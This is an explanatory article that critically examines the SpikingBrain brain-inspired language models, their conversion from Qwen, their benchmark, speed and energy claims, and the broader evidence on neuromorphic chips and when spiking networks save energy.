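The gate g multiplies the old entries by numbers between 0 and 1, much as β shrinks the old potential of a leaky neuron. Pan and colleagues compare the state to human memory, which they describe as compressed and continuously updated, and to dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives input. But linear attention was already an established technique, which they trace to the 2020 paper *Transformers are RNNs*, so the biological interpretation came later. Li told Chen Zishuai that version 1.0 had established only a preliminary link with dendrites.

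SpikingBrain-7B alternates linear-attention layers with sliding-window layers and has no full-attention layers. The 76B model runs linear and sliding-window attention side by side in 24 of its 28 layers and combines linear attention with full attention in the other four.

The conversion works because all these kinds of attention use queries, keys and values. The team could therefore keep Qwen's weights for computing them, add a few new parameters such as the gates, and correct the differences with further training.

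### Copied experts and borrowed data

Between its attention operations, a transformer processes each token separately in feed-forward networks, which hold most of its parameters. For the 76B model, the team turned 21 of Qwen's 28 feed-forward networks into sets of 17 identical copies, or experts. A router sends each token to one of 16 experts, while the 17th processes every token, so only about 12 billion of the 76 billion parameters are active for any one token. The enlarged network at first behaves much like a single copy, but the experts diverge during training because they receive different tokens. Making the copies partly random from the start, to add variety, brought no meaningful improvement.

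The team then trained both models on the additional text, starting with 100 billion tokens in sequences of up to 8,000 tokens. Two shorter stages raised the maximum length to 32,000 and then 128,000. Finally, the team tuned the models on 1.15 million examples of instructions, dialogue and reasoning. The reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1 models, which are conventional language models.

Pan and colleagues say they used 150 billion tokens, about 2% of the roughly 10 trillion that developers typically need to train a model from scratch. Xinhua reported this as training on "extremely low data volumes", and Sankaran (2025) quoted the 2% figure in *The Independent*, in *China claims brain-like AI breakthrough '100 times faster than traditional models'*.

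The 2% figure excludes the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5-7B. SpikingBrain-7B started from Qwen's weights, so it depends on about 18.15 trillion tokens in total, slightly more than Qwen itself. The figure is a useful measure of how little extra training data developers need to change the architecture of an existing language model. It does not resolve the objection that language models need far more text than people do, because someone has to train the original model first.

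### Turning activations into spikes

The last step changes the activations, the numbers that enter each matrix of weights. The network first sets a threshold from their average size and then counts how many thresholds fit into each activation:

threshold = mean(|x|) / k

count = round(x / threshold)

The constant k controls how much the neurons fire. If the activations are 0.9, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.7, their average size, ignoring signs, is 0.5. Dividing that by k = 2 gives a threshold of 0.25. The network divides each activation by the threshold, rounds the result to a whole-number count, and writes the count in binary over three time steps. A pulse is worth 1 in the first step, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, and it can be positive or negative.

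| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Divided by 0.25 | 3.6 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −2.8 |
| Count | 4 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Step 1 (worth 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Step 2 (worth 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Step 3 (worth 4) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the twelve slots contain a pulse and eight are silent, which is a sparsity of 67%.

Suppose a unit receives these inputs through the weights 3, 2, 5 and −1. An ordinary network would compute 0.9 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.3. The spiking version only adds or subtracts the weights of the inputs that fire, which gives −2 + 1 = −1 in the first step, 1 in the second and 3 in the third. The steps are worth 1, 2 and 4, so the total is −1 + 2 + 12 = 13. Multiplying this by the threshold gives 3.25.

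The difference between 3.3 and 3.25 comes entirely from the rounding. Rounding numbers to multiples of a fixed step is integer quantisation, which developers of ordinary language models use to save memory and energy. They would call the "threshold" the scale. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, the paper on the next version, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call integers and spike sequences "mathematically isomorphic", meaning that each converts into the other without loss.

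Spiking represents the integers as pulses in a series of slots. A neuromorphic chip could skip the eight silent slots and replace most of the multiplication with addition. Because the threshold follows the average activation, typical counts stay small and most slots are empty. A GPU cannot benefit from the empty slots, so on GPUs the team runs the network with the integers, without producing the pulses.

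SpikingBrain keeps little of the usual spiking neuron, since its neurons' potential does not leak and their input does not build up over time. The network computes the whole activation first, then encodes it as pulses over several time steps. A pulse in the third step counts four times as much as one in the first, whereas all the pulses of a leaky neuron count the same. The team also describes codes with equal pulses, but these need 100 steps to represent a count of 100, instead of seven. Pan and colleagues made these simplifications because leaks and resets make training large networks slow and unstable.

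The network also doesn't have to learn with spikes. The team can add them after training, using 128 text samples to set how the weights are quantised. For the 7B model, this takes about an hour and a half on one GPU.

### What the conversion cost in ability

Most of the published test scores come from the versions without spikes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.84% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.21%. Pan and colleagues say their model recovers nearly 90% of the original Qwen model's performance. Guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four options, and SpikingBrain keeps about 83% of Qwen's margin above that. It scored about the same as Llama 3.1 8B (65.74%), so the claim that it matches some open models of its size is fair, though Llama 3.1 was more than a year old when SpikingBrain came out.

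In a separate set of tests, the 76B model scored 73.58% on MMLU, compared with 75.31% for Qwen, the model it came from, and was also slightly behind on the other four tests, despite having about ten times as many parameters. After tuning, both SpikingBrain models were much worse than Qwen at following instructions, scoring 43% and 50% on a standard test where Qwen scored 73%. The team attributes this to limited data.

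Adding the spikes, together with 8-bit weights, lowered scores only slightly further. The average over seven tests fell from 70.0% to 68.8% for the 7B model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger one. A lower k left more slots silent but reduced the score. The 7B model averaged 67.4% with 73% of slots silent at k = 2, and 69.4% with 66% silent at k = 4. The team chose k = 3.

Most of the loss comes from the new attention. The team tested this on a smaller Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, retraining each variant on the same 5 billion tokens:

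| Variant | MMLU | Finding a fact in 4,000 tokens | Finding a fact in 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 61.78 | 100 | 98.41 |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens | 61.74 | 100 | 47.60 |
| Linear attention | 39.87 | 36.16 | 39.40 |
| Both in alternate layers, as in SpikingBrain-7B | 56.08 | 96.83 | 44.44 |

With spikes alone, the same model scored 61.17 on MMLU. The sliding window, which has no particular connection with memory in the brain, did better than SpikingBrain-7B's mixture on every test in the table, but it needed about twice as much memory. With a window of only 128 tokens, it found almost nothing, so linear attention stores more in a very small space. More training might narrow the gap, since 5 billion tokens is a small amount.

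The weakness in recall matters because the team promotes SpikingBrain for very long texts. Li told Chen Zishuai that such a model could read an entire body of legal or medical documents at once without losing the connections between clauses. But on RULER, a benchmark that includes finding facts hidden in long texts, SpikingBrain-7B scored only 17% at 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller conventional model, scored 59%. Pan and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to their training data, which joined short texts together instead of using naturally long ones. The 76B model, which has full attention in four layers, did better. It beat Qwen on three of six tasks with texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

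### Where the speed and energy figures come from

The speed tests measured how long a model takes to read a prompt and produce its first token. With a prompt of one million tokens, SpikingBrain-7B took 1.05 seconds on 32 Nvidia H100 chips and Qwen took 27.9 seconds, so SpikingBrain was 26.5 times faster. The two models passed data between the chips differently, which may account for part of the difference.

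The claimed speed-up of more than 100 times, which made the headline in *The Independent*, is for a prompt of four million tokens. SpikingBrain took 1.07 seconds to process it on 128 chips. The team could not run Qwen at that length, so it extrapolated Qwen's time from shorter prompts. The estimate is reasonable, because if Qwen's time grew fourfold between one million and four million tokens, it would reach about 112 seconds, or 104 times as long as SpikingBrain's. However, SpikingBrain never trained on sequences longer than 128,000 tokens, and the timing does not show whether it can make use of four million.

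The advantage shrinks at more ordinary lengths. On a single chip from the Chinese company MetaX, SpikingBrain-7B took 12.0 seconds to read 128,000 tokens and write 128 more, compared with 45.1 seconds for Qwen. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with sliding-window attention and no spikes, took 11.9 seconds. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen was slightly faster than SpikingBrain in one of the two software packages the team tried.

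Spikes did not make the model faster in the team's own experiments, although Xinhua credits the 26.5-fold speed-up to "event-driven spiking neurons". In the 1.7B model, the new attention cut the time for 128,000 tokens from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds. Adding spikes left the time at 4.7 seconds, because a GPU works only with the integer spike counts. The full combination of attention, experts and spikes took 5.1 seconds.

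The argument for spikes is therefore about energy. In SpikingBrain-7B, an activation produces 1.13 pulses on average, and 18% of activations produce none. About 94% of the counts are 7 or less, so they fit into three steps. Pan and colleagues report that 69% of the slots contain no pulse. Some of these empty slots result from binary notation, since half the digits are zeros when the numbers from 0 to 7 are written with three binary digits each.

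The team estimates from the 1.13 pulses that energy use falls by a factor of 43. In published measurements of an older generation of chips, one multiplication and addition of 16-bit numbers takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Adding an 8-bit weight takes about 0.03 picojoules, so 1.13 additions take about 0.034. The same step with ordinary 8-bit integers takes 0.23 picojoules, so quantisation alone accounts for a factor of 6.5 and spikes for the remaining factor of about 6.8.

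The estimate covers only this arithmetic and leaves out the energy used by the circuits that detect and route the pulses. The team's related estimate for memory assumes that a chip can skip the weights of silent inputs one by one, although real memory delivers data in blocks. Pan and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions. They did not run SpikingBrain on a neuromorphic chip, so they have not measured the saving on real hardware.

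### SpikingBrain 2.0

The second version, from April 2026, has 5 billion parameters and comes in two forms, one for text and one for text and images. The text model started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer Alibaba model already trained to follow instructions.

Its main change is sparse attention, which applies to only selected parts of the text. Nine of the 36 layers use mixture of block attention (MoBA), which divides the text into blocks, compares the query with an average of the keys in each block, and applies ordinary attention to the best matches. In the last stages of training, it selected 12 blocks of 4,000 tokens each. MoBA reduces computation but doesn't save memory, because every key and value must stay available.

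Another 26 layers use sparse state expansion, a form of linear attention. It splits the state into several tables, and each token writes to only some of them. In the example with the overlapping keys, the third token could have written to a different table and left the 5 intact. These layers also have a small sliding window. The last layer keeps full attention.

Pan and colleagues compare this selective memory with the way the hippocampus and the neocortex, two brain structures involved in memory, suppress irrelevant signals. But they arranged the layers using test scores rather than anatomy. They replaced one layer at a time, measured how far the scores dropped, and gave MoBA to the layers where the drop was sharpest. They also returned to ordinary feed-forward networks, without the experts they had likened to specialised parts of the brain.

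Training became much more efficient. The converted model learned to imitate the original Qwen model's outputs and internal signals, and recovered 96% of Qwen's MMLU score with 3 billion tokens. The text model needed 14 billion tokens before tuning, about a tenth as many as version 1.0. Training both models took fewer than 7,000 chip-hours in total on Nvidia A100s, or about nine days on 32 chips.

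The team reports that SpikingBrain 2.0 reaches more than 95% of the performance of Qwen3-4B. This figure compares its average of 66.31 on eight tests with 69.58 for Qwen3-4B-Base, which Alibaba had not yet tuned to follow instructions. The original model that the team converted averaged 74.13, and SpikingBrain 2.0 kept 89% of that. It did slightly better than the original on three common-sense tests. The largest loss was again in recall, where it scored 51% on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 86% for the original, though this was still three times the score of SpikingBrain-7B.

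SpikingBrain 2.0 was also weaker at difficult mathematics. Its reasoning version solved 33% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 47% after further training with a Qwen model as its teacher. Qwen's own reasoning model of the same size solved 77%. Pan and colleagues think their training data contained too few problems of this difficulty.

The team measured the speed of both models this time. At four million tokens on 32 H100 chips, SpikingBrain 2.0 produced its first token in 46 seconds, about ten times faster than Qwen, which took 471. On eight A100 chips, it could process more than ten million tokens, while Qwen ran out of memory at four million. At 128,000 tokens, it started its answer sooner than Qwen but then wrote more slowly, at 9 milliseconds per token compared with 6.3.

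Version 2.0 also offers two number formats. One turns activations into 8-bit integers and then into spikes, as before, which lowers the average test score by 0.7% and leaves 64% of the slots without a spike. The other uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, which recent GPUs process quickly, and involves no spikes. Pan and colleagues offer it because neuromorphic chips are still hard to get. It is the fastest version of SpikingBrain, cutting the time at four million tokens to 31 seconds.

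The team designed and simulated a circuit for the spiking format. It takes up 71% less area and draws 46 to 48% less power than their own design for ordinary 8-bit multiplication. But power is energy per second, and the spiking circuit receives its pulses one step after another, up to seven for each number. If it takes more than about twice as long to finish the same calculation, it uses more energy. The comparison does not include times, so it does not show whether the circuit saves energy.

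### The same designs in mainstream models

SpikingBrain's attention, experts and low-precision numbers are all common in language models that aren't presented as brain-inspired. Pan and colleagues cite two Chinese models that use linear attention in some of their layers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) lists more models with linear or sparse attention, including MiniMax M3, an open Chinese model from June 2026 that accepts up to a million tokens, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H. Conversion is also common. Pan and colleagues note that several industrial models have recently moved from full attention to a mixture of attention types in a similar way.

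DeepSeek-V4 shows how far conventional engineering has taken the same ideas. Every layer keeps the last 128 tokens in full and the older text in compressed form, according to LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models. Some layers merge the stored entries four to one and select the 512 most relevant results, while others merge them 128 to one and use all the results. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model needs only about 2% of the memory for keys and values that a widely used form of attention would take.

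| Part of SpikingBrain | Comparison with the brain | Mainstream counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Memory that compresses and updates | Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear |
| Sparse attention (2.0) | Selection between hippocampus and neocortex | DeepSeek-V4, MiniMax M3 |
| Mixture of experts (76B model) | Specialised regions | DeepSeek-V4, K2-Horizon |
| Activations as integers | Number of pulses | Ordinary quantisation |
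| Integers as pulses over time | Neurons that are silent most of the time | None in these models |

Conventional research also helps explain SpikingBrain's problems with recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers are good at storing knowledge and handling very short contexts, but that a model needs attention to recall anything from more than a few hundred tokens back. It predicts that even much longer training is unlikely to let linear layers replace more than a sliding window of a few thousand tokens. Pan and colleagues are more optimistic in their first paper, arguing that better data can reduce the gap. They point to Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, which retrieve information about as well as ordinary transformers. But both models keep full attention in some layers, so they also fit the less optimistic view. SpikingBrain has moved in the same direction, from no layers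 that could look up an exact token outside their window in the first 7B model to ten in version 2.0.

### Training without Nvidia

The first SpikingBrain was also meant to show that Chinese chips could train a large model. The team used hundreds of MetaX C550 chips, and one run lasted more than two weeks without interruption. While training the 7B model, the chips reached 23.4% of their theoretical computing speed, close to the 25.8% the team measured on Nvidia A800s. In a test that ran the finished model, a MetaX chip processed 77% to 93% as many tokens per second as an Nvidia A100, doing best with longer texts.

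Pan and colleagues, who include two MetaX employees, also describe the difficulties. They had to use old versions of standard software. When they spread long sequences over several machines, training sometimes ran out of memory or froze until they changed how the chips coordinated.

These results are good evidence that MetaX chips can be used to convert a model of this size, which matters to a country under export controls. They don't show that the chips could have trained the original model. The 7B model processed 1,558 tokens per second on each chip, so 500 chips would need about nine months to process Qwen's 18 trillion training tokens, and the longest run the team describes lasted weeks. Brain-inspired design also had little to do with these results. The team compared MetaX and Nvidia chips running the same network, and a conventional transformer would have worked just as well for that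 comparison.

Xinhua reported that SpikingBrain had been "trained and inferred entirely on home-grown GPU computing". This is true of the training, but the 26.5-fold speed-up in the same article was measured on Nvidia H100s. Version 2.0 used Nvidia chips for training and speed tests.

### The link to general intelligence

The experiments don't support Xinhua's further claim that the model allows "intelligence to emerge from spiking neurons". SpikingBrain got nearly all its knowledge from Qwen, which learned it by predicting the next token, and on average it scores slightly higher with the spikes switched off. The project's papers make the more modest claim that ideas from the brain can make large models more efficient. The models do run more efficiently on long texts, but this is because of attention methods that other developers use without drawing on the brain.

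Li ultimately hopes to reach general intelligence through neurons with richer internal workings. For SpikingBrain, however, the team had to reduce the neuron to a rounding rule before it would work in a large model. That was a reasonable engineering decision, but it means neither version tests his idea. A fair test would train two networks from scratch on the same data, one with complex neurons and one with ordinary units, and compare what they learn. Li told Chen Zishuai that the team would keep looking for a way to build the dynamics of real neurons into large models, and the team has announced a version 3.0.

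## Brain-inspired chips and the energy argument

The human brain runs on 20 to 25 watts, while training and serving language models takes data centres full of chips that draw several hundred watts each. Advocates of brain-inspired AI argue that computers built more like brains could be intelligent on far less power. Several Chinese groups have built brain-inspired chips, and the SpikingBrain team's predicted energy savings for its language models depend on this kind of hardware.

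### What the comparison with the brain leaves out

Watts measure how fast something uses energy, so a fair comparison also needs the time taken and the work done. At 25 watts, a brain uses about 4,400 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Ten thousand 700-watt chips would use about 15 million kilowatt-hours in a 90-day training run, roughly what 3,500 brains use in 20 years. But developers can then copy the trained model to serve millions of people, whereas each new brain has to spend decades learning from the beginning.

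The 25-watt figure for the brain leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped its wiring, whereas a language model starts from random weights. The figure also excludes the energy used by the rest of the body and by the parents and teachers who bring a person up. Nobody has a useful estimate of how much energy these would add.

A language model can use less energy than a human brain per unit of output. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces a token about every 1.1 seconds, so their brain uses roughly 28 joules per token. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured 0.72 joules per token for a Llama model with one billion parameters, running on an Nvidia H200 chip that was handling 16 requests at once, in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*. This figure covers only the GPU. Larger models use more energy per token,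 and a model this small is far less capable than a person.

The brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible on 25 watts. It is much less clear which of the brain's many features make this possible. Neuromorphic chips copy two of these features, using spikes and storing memory where computation happens.

### How a neuromorphic chip works

A GPU keeps most of a large model's weights in separate memory and has to move them to the processor. *Sustainable AI* (2025) reports that memory access and communication use more energy than arithmetic on specialised hardware. GPU operators reduce the energy used to move weights by batching, or processing many requests together, so that the chip can use each weight several times per fetch.

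A neuromorphic chip divides its memory among many small cores. In the designs that *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) describes, each core stores a few hundred to a few thousand neurons and the weights of the connections leading to them. When a neuron fires, and only then, its core sends a message to every core that contains one of its targets. The receiving core reads the weight of each connection, adds it to the target neuron's potential and checks whether that neuron has reached its threshold.

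Many of these chips still run in time steps. On Intel's Loihi chips, every core waits at the end of a step until the slowest one has finished. Asynchronous chips have no global clock, and their circuits start working whenever a spike arrives. All chips also draw some static power, even when idle. Oh and Lee cite published measurements on Loihi 2 in which static power made up 58 to 88% of the total.

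GPUs benefit much less from silent neurons. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, give two reasons. GPU threads work in lockstep, so a thread that skips a zero usually has to wait for the others, and GPU memory is designed to deliver long continuous blocks rather than scattered weights. A spiking model can therefore use a lot of energy on a GPU. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports about 2.8 joules per token for a spiking language model with 194 million parameters on an Nvidia gaming card, compared with 0.9 for a GPT-2 model of similar size. The energy figures are rough estimates from a single power reading, but the spiking model was also four times slower.

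### From Tianjic to Darwin Monkey

Shi Luping's group at Tsinghua University presented its Tianjic chip in the August 2019 *Nature* paper *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*. The chip has 156 cores with about 40,000 neurons and 10 million connections, and it draws around one watt. It can run both spiking and ordinary neural networks. In the group's demonstration, one Tianjic chip controlled a riderless bicycle that kept its balance, followed a person, avoided obstacles and responded to spoken commands. This was good evidence that one small chip can run several kinds of network at once, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each network had a narrow task.

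Speck, which Yao Man, Li Guoqi and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2024, is a much more specialised chip. It combines an asynchronous processor with an event camera, whose pixels send a signal only when the brightness changes. The processor draws 0.42 milliwatts at rest, and the team reports that the system uses as little as 0.70 milliwatts on tasks such as recognising gestures. Li also leads the SpikingBrain project, but Speck is far too small for a language model.

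Zhejiang University has concentrated on scale. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip that supports up to 2.35 million neurons. The chip has a grid of 24 by 24 nodes, one of which manages the chip while the other 575 simulate neurons. Programmers can choose the neuron model and the learning rule through ten main instructions. Ma and colleagues also compressed the list of connections, which reduced the memory for image-recognition networks by a factor of 6.8 to 200.8.

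In August 2025, the university unveiled Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, a computer with 960 of these chips. Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) says it has more than two billion neurons and typically draws 2,000 watts, about the same as three of Nvidia's H100 chips at full load. Darwin Monkey has about twice as many neurons as Hala Point, Intel's machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, but may have fewer connections. Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* gives Hala Point 128 billion connections, while EHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025) gives Darwin Monkey "over 100 billion".

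Zhejiang University says its machine's neuron count approaches that of a macaque. But the machine has only about 50 connections per neuron, whereas neurons in a primate's brain typically have thousands. The machine also draws 2,000 watts, or nearly a microwatt per neuron. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and runs on 25 watts, so it uses about 3,000 times less power per neuron, and its neurons are far more complex.

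The university also says that Darwin Monkey runs a "DeepSeek brain-inspired large model" that can reason, write and solve mathematical problems. It doesn't give the model's size, test scores, speed or energy per token. DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion parameters, several times the number of connections in the machine, so Darwin Monkey probably runs a smaller version. Without a test score and an energy figure for the same model, the demonstration is weak evidence that the hardware saves energy.

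### A language model on Intel's Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed energy figures for a language model on a neuromorphic chip. The model has 370 million parameters and replaces attention with a recurrent state of fixed size. Its main weights are limited to three values (negative, zero and positive), so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying.

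The table compares the energy these models use per generated token. The first three rows are for a single request. The last row comes from Vellaisamy and colleagues and includes the energy for reading a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Chip | Requests at once | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370M, three-valued weights | Loihi 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
| The same model | Nvidia H100 | 1 | about 10 |
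| 400M, Llama design | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | 1 | 0.72 at best |
| 1B, Llama design | Nvidia H200 | 16 | 0.72 |

Loihi 2 used a little over half as much energy as the Jetson, a small GPU for robots and other devices, and was almost three times as fast. The Loihi figures are estimates from a preliminary version that Intel researchers expected to improve. The models on the Jetson ran at 16-bit precision, and quantising them would probably have reduced their energy use. The Jetson models may also have been better. A Qwen model with 500 million parameters, which used 0.79 joules on the Jetson, averaged 51% on six language tests, compared with 40% for the model on Loihi.

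The H100 looks very wasteful in this table because it served only one request. With 16 requests, the H200 used less than twice as much energy per token as Loihi 2 while running a model about three times as large. The prompts, precision and model designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but Loihi 2's large advantage over data-centre GPUs clearly depends on leaving those GPUs mostly idle. Loihi 2 makes more sense for a device that answers one user at a time.

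The model on Loihi also passes 16-bit numbers between neurons instead of all-or-nothing spikes, so its savings come from other features of the chip, including local memory and arithmetic that uses little energy. The same is true of SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 216 million parameters that Oh and Lee simulated on Loihi 2. Spikes caused only about 3 in 100,000 of its weight operations, because most layers take ordinary numbers as input.

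Richter and colleagues modified the three-valued model by adding adjustable thresholds that set small activations to zero, and by training it to produce more zeros. This removed up to 76% of the multiply-and-add operations with little loss in performance. Based on measurements of the earlier model, they project that the modified model would generate text 5.4 times faster on Loihi 2 than the version without these thresholds, with a similar saving in energy.

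They also call the three-valued model the only billion-parameter language model to have run on neuromorphic hardware. That is hard to reconcile with Zhejiang's DeepSeek demonstration, which they don't discuss. Either way, model size is a problem. The 370-million-parameter version needs 24 Loihi 2 chips, one for each of its blocks. At that density, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 450 chips.

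### When spikes save energy

Most papers on large spiking networks estimate energy use instead of measuring it. They count the additions and multiply by 0.9 picojoules, the energy of one addition on an old 45-nanometre chip. Oh and Lee surveyed 17 such papers from 2023 to 2026 and found that 13 used this method or a close variant. None reported a measurement on neuromorphic hardware.

Oh and Lee then simulated three published spiking transformers for image recognition on Loihi 2. Two of them came from a group that included Li Guoqi and Xu Bo, the leaders of SpikingBrain. The simulated chips used 30 to 78 times as much energy as the papers had estimated. For the model with the largest gap, the paper reported 4.5 millijoules per image. Counting every spike that reaches a connection, as a chip has to, raises this to 8.5 millijoules. Each of these events also has to read a weight from memory,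 so it uses about 23 picojoules in total instead of 0.9, which raises the figure to 185 millijoules. Adding the energy for updating neurons and sending messages brings it to 249 millijoules, and adding static power brings it to 353.

The simulation has weaknesses. Intel has not published Loihi 2's energy per operation, so Oh and Lee took the figures for the earlier Loihi 1 and reduced them by about a third. Their settings fit two published measurements but gave only a small fraction of the real power for another. Still, under the most favourable assumptions they tried, the models used at least 10 times the reported energy. The usual method also leaves memory out of the figures for ordinary networks, so this result doesn't show that spiking networks use more energy than ordinary ones. SpikingBrain's 43-fold saving also covers only arithmetic.

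*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares the energy needs of spiking and ordinary networks by pairing each spiking network with a quantised "twin", an ordinary network with the same structure and weights. A spiking neuron that can fire in any of T time steps can express T + 1 values by its number of spikes. An ordinary network can represent the same values with about log₂(T + 1) bits. For example, five time steps give six values, which fit into three bits.

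In simplified form, the energy for one input is

Spiking: T × r × (moving a spike + reading a weight + adding it)

Ordinary: bits × (moving one bit) + reading a weight + multiplying

where r is the spike rate, the fraction of time steps in which the input fires. Moving a spike costs 3 picojoules in Yan and colleagues' typical case, because every spike travels as a separate message with its own address. The ordinary network can send its numbers in a regular stream, at 0.25 picojoules per bit. An addition costs 0.05 picojoules. For this example, assume 0.13 for reading a weight and an average of 0.03 for multiplying, which is low because most inputs are zero and need no multiplication. With five time steps:

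Spiking: 5 × r × (3 + 0.13 + 0.05) = 15.9 × r

Ordinary: 3 × 0.25 + 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.91

The two networks use the same amount of energy when the spike rate r is 0.91 / 15.9, or 5.7%. The spiking network uses about a third as much energy as its twin at a spike rate of 2%, and about 75% more at 10%. Almost all of its energy goes into moving spikes, so making additions more efficient would save little.

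Yan and colleagues get the same 5.7% threshold as the example from their full formula. When they raised or lowered the energy figures by half, the threshold ranged from 3.4% to 10.8%. An earlier study, *Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?* (Dampfhoffer, Mesquida and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It found that spiking networks can compete with efficient ordinary ones at between 0.15 and 1.38 spikes per connection for each input, depending on the ordinary chip. The threshold in the example corresponds to 0.29 spikes per connection.

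Real networks often fire more than this. Yan and colleagues measured how active several pairs of networks were and put the results into their energy model:

| Network and task | Time steps | Spike rate | Energy compared with twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| RepVGG, large images (ImageNet) | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
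| Transformer, judging the sentiment of a sentence | 3 | 34.0% | 1.50 |
| Transformer, judging the sentiment of a sentence | 15 | 30.4% | 3.76 |

Language is the least favourable case for spiking networks. About a third of the possible spikes occur, so sending every time step in a regular stream, including the silent ones, takes less energy than sending only the spikes. The spiking network therefore sends 15 slots where its twin sends four bits, and 15/4, or 3.75, is almost exactly the energy ratio in the last row. A spiking version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters had nearly the same ratio, 3.79. With a single time step, the smaller transformer used about as much energy as its twin, but its accuracy fell from about 90% to 67%.

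SpikingBrain avoids much of this penalty because it writes its counts in binary. But Yan and colleagues classify this technique as a form of ordinary quantised network, which they call bit-serial because it processes one binary digit at a time, skipping the zeros. In their tests on small images, bit-serial networks used less energy than spike-counting networks in 11 of 12 cases. SpikingBrain's format may therefore be efficient, but any energy saving would be due as much to quantisation as to spikes.

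### What could change the result

The threshold depends on how much energy it takes to send a spike. In Yan and colleagues' typical case, moving a bit as a spike takes 12 times as much energy as moving it in a regular stream, and the spiking network used less energy in only one of 12 tests on small images. When they set the two energies equal, it used less in all 12. Sending fewer spikes also helps. When each neuron fired at most once and encoded its value in the spike's timing, the spiking network used less energy in seven of the 12 tests.

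A theoretical argument also favours spiking networks for data that unfolds over time. Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs*, divide a network's energy by a measure of how complex a function it could represent. On this basis, they find ordinary networks more efficient only in certain conditions. Longer sequences favour the spiking network if the ordinary network's depth is fixed. But the measure is an upper limit that networks may not reach, and in their experiment the ordinary network's actual complexity grew considerably faster with size. They also assume that the ordinary network multiplies every number, including zeros, and they don't compare spikes with low-precision integers.

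Measurements on real chips are mixed. Li, Lemaire and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency analysis of Artificial vs Spiking Neural Networks on FPGAs*, ran image-recognition networks on reprogrammable chips and found that the spiking versions were in general clearly less efficient. *Sustainable AI* notes that neuromorphic hardware can use events in ways that classical digital hardware can't, so tests on conventional circuits may underestimate the efficiency of spiking networks.

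The case for spikes is strongest when the sensor produces events. An ordinary camera sends a complete image many times a second even if nothing moves, and a spiking network has to convert each image into pulses. An event camera such as the one in Speck sends almost nothing when the scene is still, so the chip can stay idle. A doorbell or a small drone might spend most of its time in this state, so low resting power matters more than the energy used per operation.

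Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based optical flow on neuromorphic processor*, made one of the fairest comparisons of this kind. They trained a spiking and an ordinary network to estimate motion from an event camera, gave both a similarly low activity of about 5%, and ran them on the same neuromorphic chip. The spiking network used 927 microjoules, about a quarter less than the ordinary one, which is a real but modest advantage. The chip also skipped the zeros in the ordinary network, so event-driven hardware can provide much of its benefit without spikes.

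### Export controls and training

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. This gives Chinese institutes a reason to look for chips that save energy through their design instead of the smallest transistors. Tianjic, for instance, uses a 28-nanometre process, which is several generations old. Zhejiang University reports that it used Chinese-made wafers to build a version of Darwin Monkey's servers in which 64 chips share one wafer. Signals between chips travel a much shorter distance on a wafer than on circuit boards, which should reduce the energy needed to move spikes.

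Neuromorphic chips could become a useful alternative to foreign products in small devices with sensors. But export controls create shortages mostly in data centres, where developers train large models and serve many users at once. Batching makes GPUs efficient there, and a neuromorphic system needs hundreds of chips to store even a medium-sized language model. Chinese GPUs, like the MetaX chips used to train the first SpikingBrain, are a more direct substitute.

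Training a model on neuromorphic chips is even harder than running a finished one. Backpropagation has to store the network's activity, and each core has little memory for it. The chips also usually store weights at low precision, which can lose small weight changes that matter in training.

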